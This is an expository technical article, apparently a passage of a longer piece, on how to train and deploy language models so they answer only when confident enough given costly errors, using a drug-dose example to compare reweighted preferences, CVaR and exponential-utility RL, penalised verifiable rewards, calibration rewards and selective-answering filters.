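A weight of 99 makes each recorded error count more but doesn't increase the number recorded. If raters check answers about one group of drugs and find no mistakes, they need about 300 such answers to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, they would still have a 37% chance of finding no errors in 100 answers.

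Payments need large samples for the same reason. If 95% of answers are worth +1 and 5% are worth −99, single judgements have a standard deviation of about 22 around the average of −4. Estimating that average with a standard error of 1 takes about 475 comparisons. If one comparison in a thousand concerned drug doses, a dataset of 25,000 would contain only about 25 of them. At the same 5% error rate, there would be a 28% chance that none showed a wrong dose. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers, a 95% chance of finding even one example requires about 30,000 random comparisons. A network that generalises well can use information from similar questions, so these figures are a guide for each group of questions that it treats alike.

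Developers can look for dangerous examples instead of waiting for them. Dai and colleagues had researchers attack the model between rounds of training and added the successful prompts to the data. Ji and colleagues generated prompts for each level of severity. Both methods supply many more harmful responses, but the frequency of those responses in the data no longer matches their frequency in use, so the weights have to account for the difference.

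In the drug example, suppose a developer adds wrong doses until they make up half of the answers in the comparisons, although the assistant gets only 5% wrong in use. The odds of a wrong answer in the comparisons are then 19 times too high, so the correct weight is 99/19, or about 5.2. Keeping the weight at 99 would count the danger twice and raise the threshold in use to about 99.95%. The correction requires knowing the assistant's real error rate, which changes during training, so the developer has to remeasure it and adjust the weights after each round.

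## Does risk-sensitive reinforcement learning solve the problem?

A developer can also change what the assistant maximises without changing the preference data or the reward model. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, so many good answers can make up for a few disastrous ones. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning gives bad outcomes more weight. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a betting game. A player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning the amount staked. Staking everything each time produces the highest average, about 268 tokens, but leaves the player with nothing 74% of the time, so a risk-averse player stakes less.

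### Two risk-averse objectives

One option is exponential utility, which replaces the average reward with

$$-\frac{1}{k}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-kR}\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward and $k$ sets the degree of risk aversion. When $k$ is close to zero this is the ordinary average, and as $k$ grows the worst outcomes dominate. Maximising it is the same as replacing each reward $R$ with $-e^{-kR}$ and maximising the average. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, trace such reward transformations to Howard and Matheson's work of 1972.

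Exponential utility is easy to add to current training. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a version that changes only the weight each sampled response gets in the update. However, "risk-sensitive" methods are not always cautious. That paper uses a positive exponent, which favours the best responses, to encourage exploration, whereas training a cautious assistant requires a negative one. *RiskPO* (2025) also uses a risk measure to keep a model exploring, on problems with checkable answers.

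The other option is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary average. In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula that makes it easier to optimise:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - R)_+\big]\Big\}$$

Here $(\eta - R)_+$ is the amount by which the reward falls short of $\eta$, or zero if it doesn't. The number $\eta$ is a guess at where the worst fraction begins. Luo and Delage (2026) note in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that the best guess is the $\alpha$-quantile of the reward.

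Suppose a reward model scores a correct dose at +1, declining to answer at 0 and a wrong dose at −5, and the assistant gives a wrong dose 5% of the time and a correct one otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.06$, setting $\eta = 1$ gives 1 − (0.05 × 6)/0.06 = −4. Setting $\eta$ to 0 gives −4.17, and setting it to −5 gives −5, so the maximum is −4. Averaging the worst 6% of outcomes directly also gives −4, since 5% are wrong doses and 1% are correct ones.

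### Choosing alpha means choosing a cost ratio

In this example the reward model has the order right but understates the harm, because the true penalty is 99. An assistant that maximises the average learned reward will answer whenever the chance of an error is below 1 in 6. To see whether CVaR can correct this, let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of an error and $\ell$ the learned penalty. If $\varepsilon$ is no larger than $\alpha$, the worst fraction contains all the wrong answers and some correct ones, so

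$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{-\ell\,\varepsilon + (\alpha - \varepsilon)}{\alpha} = 1 - \frac{(1+\ell)\,\varepsilon}{\alpha}$$

Declining always scores 0, so answering is better only when

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\alpha}{1+\ell}$$

With $\ell = 5$, the correct limit of 1% requires $\alpha = 6/100$. In general, $\alpha$ should be $(1+\ell)/(1+L)$, where $L$ is the true cost ratio.

CVaR can therefore repair the threshold without any new labels. But to choose $\alpha$, the developer has to know both the true cost ratio and the penalty that the reward model learned. Exponential utility has the same requirement. At $k = 0.804$, it turns the learned penalty of 5 into an effective cost ratio of 99. The table shows the highest error rate at which each objective favours answering if those settings stay fixed but the learned penalty differs.

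| Learned penalty | Average reward | CVaR, $\alpha = 0.06$ | Exponential utility, $k = 0.804$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 2% | 12% |
| 5 | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.06% | practically 0 |

CVaR is much less sensitive to the learned penalty than exponential utility is. If retraining the reward model doubles the penalty from 5 to 10, CVaR roughly halves the acceptable error rate, while exponential utility cuts it from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,600. In the last row, where the reward model has learned the true penalty, both risk-averse objectives are far too cautious.

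A single $\alpha$ also can't suit questions with different stakes. If the reward model gives every wrong dose a penalty of 5, a question about a vitamin with a true cost ratio of 9 needs an $\alpha$ of 0.6, and one about an opioid with a ratio of 999 needs 0.006. Somebody would have to tell the system which kind of question it is answering.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, find no generally accepted procedure for setting $\alpha$ in any area that uses CVaR. Energy researchers often try standard values between 0.1 and 0.01, and one behavioural study estimated $\alpha$ from people's choices. Estimating it from choices looks more promising for an assistant, but it means measuring people's attitudes to gambles, and those measurements could reveal the cost ratio directly.

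### Errors in the labels count for more

CVaR can also be written as a weighted average in which each outcome has a weight of at most $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.06$, an error in the reward for one of the worst 6% of outcomes can therefore count about 17 times as much as in an ordinary average.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analyse what happens when an adversary flips some of the preference labels. They bound the regret, which is the total shortfall in CVaR compared with the best policy over $K$ rounds of training. Up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms, the bound for their algorithm is

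$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{d\,C}{\kappa\,\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the maximum number of flipped labels, $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward, and $\kappa$ describes how strongly choices respond to differences in reward. Halving $\alpha$ raises the first term, which comes from ordinary sampling noise, by 41%, but doubles the term for flipped labels.

Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons where the reward estimate is still uncertain, because flipped labels do the most damage there. They tested it on a synthetic task with nine possible policies and four outcomes, with $\alpha$ at 0.2 and 20 flipped labels in 6,000 rounds. Average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 across four types of attack, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that weighted all comparisons equally. A simpler method that ignored the possibility of flipped labels could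 have even lower regret, but its confidence intervals stopped containing the true reward as the number of flips grew. Because the task involved no language model, the useful finding is how the damage depends on $\alpha$ rather than the size of the improvement.

In the drug example, suppose the reward model labels 1% of correct doses as wrong. With $\alpha = 0.06$, even a perfect assistant appears to reach the 1% limit, so training never favours answering. Weighting comparisons by 99 has the same weakness. Missed errors again do less damage than false alarms. If the reward model labels 36% of wrong doses as correct, the limit on errors rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

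### Which outcomes belong in the same tail?

"The worst 6%" could mean the worst responses to one prompt or the worst in a batch covering many prompts. Liu and colleagues calculate CVaR separately for each prompt and average the results. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) instead selects the lowest-reward responses from such a batch.

The choice matters a lot when the assistant can decline. Of the thousand drug questions from earlier, the assistant should answer only the 900 on which it is 99.9% reliable. CVaR gives the same policy when it is calculated separately for each prompt, with $\alpha = 0.06$ and a learned penalty of 5. Always answering scores +0.9 on an easy question and −5 on a hard one.

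When all thousand questions are pooled and the assistant answers only the 900, the worst 60 outcomes are about 0.9 wrong answers and 59.1 refusals, which average −0.075. Declining all thousand questions scores 0, which is better. The 899 correct answers don't count because they are outside the worst 6%. Pooling can therefore lead a sensible assistant to decline every question.

Working prompt by prompt avoids this, but only if the assistant's answers vary in a way that reflects its uncertainty. A model can instead repeat the same wrong dose in every sample. Suppose the assistant gives one fixed dose for each drug, and the dose is right for 95% of drugs. All its responses for any single drug then have the same reward, so the worst 6% are no worse than the rest. If the reward model scores every dose correctly, the average CVaR over drugs is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−5) = +0.70 at every $\alpha$,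 and training favours answering. The limit on errors is then 1 in 6, the same as without CVaR.

If the reward model can't distinguish a wrong dose from a correct one, it gives every confident answer the same score. Risk-sensitive training then has no tail of low rewards to avoid, whatever the value of $\alpha$. A reward model that predicts a range of rewards for each answer could provide that tail.

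A developer could calculate the tail over questions that the assistant finds equally uncertain, which would catch the repeated wrong doses without mixing easy questions with hard ones. But this requires a calibrated estimate of how likely each answer is to be correct, and a developer who has that estimate can apply the 99% threshold directly.

### Learning from the worst samples

Even with the right tail, the standard training method has trouble learning when to decline. It samples $N$ responses, estimates the $\alpha$-quantile $\hat q$ of their rewards, and updates the assistant using only the responses at or below it:

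$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat q} (R_i - \hat q)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

The last factor is the direction that makes response $y_i$ more likely. Since $R_i - \hat q$ is zero or negative, the update makes the worst responses less likely and ignores the others. Mead and colleagues point out that at $\alpha = 0.05$ the update discards 95% of the samples.

The samples that remain may contain no errors. If a developer draws 16 responses to each prompt, the worst 6% is about one response. On a question that the assistant gets wrong 5% of the time, 44% of sets of 16 responses contain no wrong answer.

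A second difficulty is that the update vanishes when all the worst responses are equally bad, because the difference $R_i - \hat q$ is then zero. Take one of the hard questions that the assistant gets right half the time. If it always answers, the worst 6% of its responses all score −5, so it learns nothing. The update is nonzero only if the assistant already declines more than about 88% of the time. The method therefore gives the assistant no reason to start declining the questions where it most needs to.

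Good answers can also go unnoticed, a problem researchers call blindness to success. Suppose the assistant would be wrong only 0.5% of the time on some question, so it should answer. With $\alpha = 0.06$, always answering scores +0.5 and never answering scores 0. But answering half the time scores −0.21, because the tail contains the few errors and many refusals but none of the correct answers. An assistant that starts out declining would therefore have to score worse before it could score better. Exponential utility has no such dip because it averages a transformed reward over all the samples.

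Researchers have proposed several fixes:

| Method | How it uses more of the data |
|---|---|
| Gradual risk aversion | Starts with the ordinary average and lowers $\alpha$ during training |
| Return capping | Keeps every sample but replaces rewards above a cap with the cap |
| Quantile gradients | Adds an objective based on quantiles, which can learn from all the samples |
| Learned sampler | Trains a second model to find low-reward responses |

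Mead and colleagues warn that increasing risk aversion gradually can leave training stuck near the policy with the best average return if the cautious policy is very different. Their method, return capping, has the same optimum as CVaR if the cap equals the $\alpha$-quantile of returns under the CVaR-optimal policy. It outperformed existing methods in tests that included the betting game and navigation problems. Luo and Delage report that quantile gradients improved greatly on the standard CVaR method in sequential decision problems.

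Return capping would require a carefully chosen cap for the drug question. Mead and colleagues suggest a minimum cap slightly above the score of a policy that does nothing, which here is 0, to keep the updates from vanishing. With a learned penalty of 5, a cap of 0.05 reduces the reward for a correct answer to 0.05 and produces almost exactly the right limit of 1% errors. A cap of 0.5 would allow 9%. A setting meant to help training can therefore change the assistant's effective cost ratio tenfold.

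Zhao and colleagues designed their learned sampler, RePULSe, for language models. They observe that ordinary training directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model produces it, which happens less often as training succeeds. So they train a second model to write responses that the assistant might plausibly give and that the reward model scores badly, then lower the assistant's probability of giving them.

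In a small demonstration, DistilGPT2 completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of offensive words. Under ordinary methods, that probability fell quickly and then levelled off, while under RePULSe it kept falling to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward. RePULSe also achieved a better trade-off between average reward and bad responses with models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, although with the smaller model it did so only at low rates of bad responses. It did this with half as many updates to the assistant, to allow for the extra sampling.

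The method addresses the shortage of bad examples more directly than the others. But Zhao and colleagues define a bad response as one whose reward falls below a cutoff, so the sampler doesn't target a response that recommends a dangerous dose if the reward model scores it above that cutoff.

### Results with language models

Chaudhary and colleagues tested CVaR on three tasks. In one, the model continued a film review and earned more reward for positive sentiment. In the other two, it continued text from online sources and earned more for avoiding toxic language. They first trained on whole batches, then gradually narrowed them to the responses with the lowest rewards. The table shows average scores on the prompts with the most negative or toxic openings, where higher is better.

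| Model and task | Standard RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, film reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| GPT-J, film reviews | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| GPT-2, Jigsaw comments | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| GPT-2, RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The risk-averse version did better every time. The toxicity results are more reliable because they varied little between three training runs. The film-review scores for GPT-2 varied by about 0.4 to 0.5 between runs, and the GPT-J result comes from a single run that covered 70% of the training data. The drawback was that the models became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive text.

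These scores are averages over difficult prompts, though, so they provide little information about rare bad responses to ordinary prompts. The researchers also didn't test very small values of $\alpha$. When they compared settings on film reviews, they varied $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.4. With a learned penalty of 5, those two values would correspond to cost ratios of 29 and 14.

Liu and colleagues made $\alpha$ adjustable after training. They trained one model on many values of $\alpha$, adding a small set of parameters that depend on $\alpha$ and a second network that predicts $\eta$ for each prompt. For a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, this added about 1% to the parameters and 8% to the training time. They measured CVaR at values of $\alpha$ left out of training. The table gives results on prompts from the Safe RLHF project, scored by that project's cost model with the sign reversed, so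 higher scores mean less harm.

| Model | Worst 20% of responses | Worst 80% of responses |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Untrained, with $\alpha$ stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Trained at $\alpha = 0.9$ | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained at $\alpha = 0.1$ | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Separate model for each $\alpha$ | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training on the tail made a large difference to the worst 20% of responses. The adjustable model almost matched models trained separately for each value. When Gemma 4 rather than the cost model judged safety, the separate models won 52.5% to 56.4% of comparisons with the adjustable one. Liu and colleagues report comparable performance for larger models, up to Llama-3.1-8B.

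A larger $\alpha$ offered little benefit on this task, since the model trained at 0.1 also did well on the worst 80%. The trade-off would be sharper for a medical assistant. With a learned penalty of 5, moving the setting from 0.06 to 0.6 would raise the acceptable error rate from 1% to 10%. Liu and colleagues recommend limiting users in medicine and other high-stakes fields to a validated range.

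*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) replaces Safe RLHF's limit on average cost with a constraint on the whole distribution of costs. The developer chooses how much weight to give each part of the distribution, and one choice corresponds to CVaR. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the cost model classified 97% of the CVaR version's responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. As intended, the CVaR version had lower costs in the tail in exchange for a higher average cost. It also scored lower on helpfulness.

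The advantage was less clear when the judge was independent of training. On HarmBench, a set of prompts that ask for harmful material, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version less harmful in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF less harmful in 24.9%, with the rest tied. These percentages varied by about 7 points between training runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

All these experiments concern toxic, negative or otherwise harmful text, which a scoring model can often recognise from the words alone. A wrong dose may be harder to recognise because it can differ from the right one by a single digit. The sentiment task also rewards a model for ignoring what the text has already said. One review called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse model completed the sentence with "was fantastic" and received a much higher score than the model trained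 with standard RLHF.

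## Does it help to put the penalty directly into the reward?

A program that compares each dose with a reference book would catch a wrong digit that a learned reward model might miss. Where such a check exists, developers can base the reward on its result instead of on preferences, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR suits mathematics problems and factual questions with a known answer. In the usual version, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0.

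### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that when a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, abstaining is never optimal, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. If a correct answer scores 1, an assistant that is only 5% sure of a dose scores 0.05 points on average by guessing and 0 by declining. The confidence threshold for answering is therefore effectively zero, when it should be 99%.

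The paper mainly criticizes the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined grade answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model that admits uncertainty will therefore rank below an otherwise identical one that guesses, and adding a few tests for false claims won't change that.

The proposed remedy is to use the scoring rule behind the drug example and state the confidence target $t$ and its penalty, $t/(1-t)$, in each question. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have similarly deducted marks for wrong answers. Ideally the penalty would match the real harm, but according to the paper this is impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the user. Stating the target openly at least lets one model do well at every setting, even if the target is arbitrary. In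 the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again trace unwarranted guessing to next-word prediction and accuracy-based evaluations.

Stating a penalty does little by itself, since finished models barely respond to one. The remaining possibility is to train them with it.

### One penalty per model

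*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and −1 for a mistake, a cost ratio of 1. It trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions from CRAG, with retrieved documents supplied for each one. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and correct ones rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. A reward that scored answers only as right or wrong produced more correct answers (60.3%), but 39.5% were wrong and the model almost never abstained.

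This is a large improvement for such a simple change, though the model would still lose about 19 points per question at a cost ratio of 99. Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The model abstained on 15.4% of questions when the reward was −0.5, which puts the threshold at 25%, and on 33.7% when it was +0.5, which puts the threshold at 75%.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) used a method they call Reinforced Hesitation to train a separate model for each of several penalties. The table shows their results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,538 competition mathematics problems. The last column applies a cost ratio of 99 to the same answers.

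| Penalty in training | Threshold | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Points per problem at 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | −10.4 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | −5.3 |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | −5.1 |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | −4.4 |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | −2.1 |

Larger penalties make the model decline more often, and it tends to decline problems it would otherwise get wrong. On the problems that the penalty-1 model usually declined, the penalty-0 model was right only 34% of the time, compared with 88% overall. But if the penalty for each error were 99, even the most cautious model would score worse than a model that declined every problem.

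A developer could train with a penalty of 99, but steep penalties can lead to a model that never answers. On logic puzzles, a smaller model made errors less than 1% of the time at a penalty of 10 and declined every puzzle at 20. On multiple-choice medical questions, it answered 7% at a penalty of 5, with 87% accuracy, and declined 99.6% at a penalty of 10. Declining may have been the right choice, since the model got only half the questions right when it had to answer. But once a model declines every question, all its responses earn the same reward and it can't learn from them. The puzzle model came close to this at a penalty of 10, when it declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training. By step 300, it declined only 10% of them.

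Mohamadi and colleagues also tried asking the most cautious model first and passing each refused question to a less cautious one. This raised correct answers on the mathematics problems to 90.0%, with an average of only 1.58 queries, but wrong answers rose to 10.0%. That may be acceptable if someone checks the answers, but it loses the caution needed when some mistakes are far worse than others.

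### One model for many targets

A medical assistant needs different thresholds for questions about vitamins and opioids, and training a separate model for each is cumbersome. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train one model that handles every threshold. Their method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, picks a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each training question, states it in the prompt with the matching penalty, and applies that penalty in the reward.

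The approach failed, because after training on mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model declined to answer and gave wrong answers at about the same rates whatever the target. It declined too often at a target of 0, when it should have answered everything, and still gave wrong answers at a target of 1. Wu and colleagues attributed this to noise from training on so many targets at once.

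### How the penalty cancels

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a more specific cause in the training algorithm. Explicit Risk Thresholding uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), as does TruthRL. For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses, often eight, and gives each response an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

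Here $R_i$ is the response's reward, and $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely.

Suppose a group contains only two different rewards. A fraction $\rho$ of the responses get the higher reward $r_H$ and the rest get the lower reward $r_L$. Then

$$r_H - \bar R = (1-\rho)(r_H - r_L), \qquad \sigma_R = (r_H - r_L)\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$$

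The difference $r_H - r_L$ appears in both expressions, so it cancels when one is divided by the other:

$$A_H = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}, \qquad A_L = -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

If six of eight responses decline and two give a wrong dose, each refusal has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong dose has an advantage of −1.73, whether the penalty is 1 or 99.

A group provides no training signal when all its responses get the same reward. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain a correct answer, a refusal and a wrong answer. When He and colleagues repeated the failed experiment, such groups were rare from the start and became rarer. Doubling the group size to 16 did not help the model distinguish the targets.

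Suppose again that the assistant gives one fixed dose for each drug and is right about 95% of them. A group can then contain refusals and correct doses, or refusals and wrong doses, but never both correct and wrong doses. For a given number of refusals, a correct dose pushes the assistant towards answering as strongly as a wrong dose pushes it towards refusing, so the pushes towards answering outnumber the others by 95 to 5. Training therefore favours answering whenever confidence exceeds 50%, the same threshold that ordinary comparisons produce, however large the penalty is.

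If the assistant's doses vary from sample to sample, some groups contain all three outcomes and the penalty has some effect. But with eight responses per group, the threshold can't rise above about 78%, because a larger penalty also raises the standard deviation. A developer can therefore set the right penalty and check every answer perfectly, but the penalty can still lose its effect during optimization.

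### Keeping the penalty

He and colleagues call their own method RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets). Its first change is to stop dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, so the advantage becomes $R_i - \bar R$, which grows with the penalty.

This creates a new problem, because the penalty $t/(1-t)$ grows without limit as the target approaches 1. A few questions with high targets could then dominate the training updates and make them unstable. The second change multiplies all the rewards for a question by $(1-t)^b$, where $b$ is zero or more. If $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected reward for answering becomes

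$$p(1-t)^b - (1-p)\,t\,(1-t)^{b-1} = (1-t)^{b-1}(p-t)$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$, so the threshold stays the same. At a target of 0.9, the rewards are +1 and −9 when $b = 0$, and +0.1 and −0.9 when $b = 1$. The third change raises $b$ steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so that the model gets strong signals early and more stable updates later.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 mathematics and reading comprehension questions, then tested it on eight benchmarks. With RLEC, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with TruthRL, Explicit Risk Thresholding or a right-or-wrong reward barely changed. When the researchers restored the division by the standard deviation, the RLEC model's behavior also stopped varying with the target,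 which is strong evidence that the division helps cause this insensitivity.

The model responds to the accuracy target but doesn't reach it. At a target of 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points, so answers that are 81% accurate lose an average of 0.9 points each. A 30-billion-parameter version came much closer, falling short by an average of 0.1 percentage points across the ten targets tested when all the test questions were pooled.

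Even without dividing by the standard deviation, a model may respond only weakly to the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that omits this step, and also trained one model on several penalties stated in the prompt. That model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points between the separately trained models. It did slightly worse than a model trained throughout on the average penalty, 3.6. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the changing penalties acted partly as noise during training.

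Training length may explain some of the difference. Their model had trained for 150 steps, while RLEC began to separate its highest target from the others only about halfway through a run of almost 600 steps. The scaling matters too: the model failed to distinguish the targets when He and colleagues kept $b$ at 1 throughout, and abstention fluctuated sharply when they kept it at 0. Each setting had only one training run, so the best schedule is uncertain.

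### Where the model lacks the facts

RLEC's weakest results were on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions. When it had to answer every question, the 4-billion-parameter model got only about 5% right, so it should have declined nearly all of them at any substantial accuracy target. On the questions it chose to answer, its accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below the target, which implies that only about 8% of those answers were correct. Its average score across the targets was below zero, so it would have done better by declining every question.

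The larger model was slightly more accurate, but still 37 points below the target. This matters for the drug example because a dose, like the answers in SimpleQA-Verified, is a fact to recall. There may be no sign that a recalled dose is wrong, whereas an error in a mathematics problem may lead to a visible contradiction in the model's working.

### Training a model to report its confidence

Another approach is to reward the model for stating how likely its answer is to be correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) calls this Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, and earns

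$$y - (c - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is $p^2 - (c-p)^2$, which is highest when the model reports $c = p$. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse in the paper's experiments, while RLCR improved it and kept accuracy high.

Wu and colleagues arrived at the same formula by rescaling the rewards for all possible targets to a common range and averaging them. Training on this average worked where training on one random target at a time had failed. On very hard mathematics problems, their model gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 72% before training. On SimpleQA, which wasn't part of its training, the figure rose from 56% to 70%.

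Because the average gives every target equal weight, targets above 0.99 account for only 1% of it. If an assistant is right 95% of the time but reports 99.5%, its expected reward falls by 0.002, although the same overstatement loses 4 points per answer in the drug example. Wu and colleagues also tried a logarithmic version that gives more weight to targets near 0 and 1. It reduced errors more on two sets of competition problems, though the stated confidence was slightly less well calibrated.

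An RLCR model still needs a separate rule that turns its confidence into a decision to answer or decline. Mohamadi and colleagues applied the optimal threshold to such a model and compared it with their own, which was trained for one known penalty. At a penalty of 10, the RLCR model made errors on 2.6% of the mathematics problems and theirs on 2.8%, but the RLCR model answered only 42.7% correctly, compared with 62.9% for theirs.

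The comparison with RLEC is closer. He et al. scored both methods by giving $1-t$ points for a correct answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for declining, and averaging the scores over all targets and questions.

| Model and method | Average shortfall from target | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, RLCR | 9.0 points | 0.235 |
| 4 billion parameters, RLEC | 1.3 points | 0.214 |
| 30 billion parameters, RLCR | 2.5 points | 0.236 |
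| 30 billion parameters, RLEC | 0.1 points | 0.261 |

At the smaller size, RLEC followed the target more closely but lost some useful answers. At the larger size, it did better on both measures. RLCR also had a practical weakness at high cost ratios, because the tested model reported confidence to only one decimal place. It had no values between 0.9 and 1.0, so a rule based on its reported confidence can't separate answers that are 95% likely to be correct from those that are 99% likely.

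### From 90% to 99%

RLEC's training targets went up to 0.90, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 9. On competition mathematics, He and colleagues tested targets up to 0.95, and abstention and accuracy continued their earlier trends. This is encouraging, but a target of 0.95 still allows five times as many errors as the 0.99 target in the drug example.

The last step is likely to be harder than the earlier ones. At a target of 0.99, setting $b = 0$ brings back the unstable penalty of 99. Setting $b = 1$ reduces the reward for a correct answer to 0.01, which gives the model little reason to answer. Errors are also rare in the samples. If the assistant is wrong 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no mistake, and if it is wrong 2% of the time, 85% contain none. Training would have to average over many questions to distinguish an acceptable error rate from one twice as high.

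The automatic check has to be extremely accurate too. Mohamadi and colleagues reviewed the answers their program had marked wrong and found that some differed from the official solution only in notation. These cases made up 1.17% of all responses from the model trained without a penalty. If the program made this mistake equally often with a model that was always right, a penalty of 99 would bring that model's average to 0.988 − 1.158 = −0.17 points per problem, so training would favour declining to answer.

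Drug doses are among the easier medical questions to check because reference books list them, but a program can't look up whether a particular patient's chest pain is safe to ignore. It also can't easily score advice such as "go to the emergency department if you can't finish a sentence", which is neither a refusal nor simply right or wrong. A developer could ask doctors or another model to grade such advice, but these graders would also reject some correct answers.

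## Can the costs be applied at deployment instead?

A developer can leave the assistant as it is and put the cost ratio into a separate filter. The assistant drafts an answer to the drug question, and the filter estimates the probability that the draft is correct. At a cost ratio of 99, the filter releases the draft if that probability is above 99%. Otherwise, the system can soften the answer, decline to give one or escalate the question to a pharmacist. Researchers call this selective answering. Changing the cutoff requires no retraining, so one assistant can use a cutoff of 90% for vitamins and 99.9% for opioids.

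Softening an answer does not necessarily lower the threshold for giving it. Suppose the system adds a note to confirm the dose with a pharmacist, and 70% of users do. They make the same phone call they would have made if the system had given no dose, so they score 0 whether the draft was right or wrong. The other 30% score +1 if it was right and −99 if it was wrong. If the draft is correct with probability $p$, the average score is $0.3 \times (100p - 99)$, which is still positive only when $p$ is above 99%. The note lowers this threshold only if checking a dose is easier than asking for one, or if users check more often when the dose is wrong.

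Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compared filters with training a model to abstain. They describe a filter partly by its coverage $c$, the share of questions it answers. If the assistant gets a share $r_0$ of all questions wrong, and a share $G$ of the withheld drafts are wrong, the error rate among released answers is

$$r = \frac{r_0 - (1-c)\,G}{c}$$

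In the thousand drug questions, withholding the 100 hard ones makes $G$ 50% and cuts the error rate from 5.1% to 0.1%.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on factual questions. On average, 59% of the withheld drafts were wrong when the filter used token probabilities, and 85% when it used agreement between samples. For TruthRL, the training method described earlier, the figure was 84%. TruthRL's remaining advantage was that training had also improved its answers. So the researchers trained each model purely for accuracy and then filtered its answers with a trained predictor. At the same coverage, the error rate averaged 1.5 points below TruthRL's and was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. A reward that encourages guessing may therefore do little harm if a good filter follows.

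None of these filters was good enough for the drug example, though. The lowest error rate in the main comparison was 2.1%, for a model that answered 46% of a set of trivia questions. At a cost ratio of 99, that error rate loses an average of 1.1 points per answer.

### Where the probability comes from

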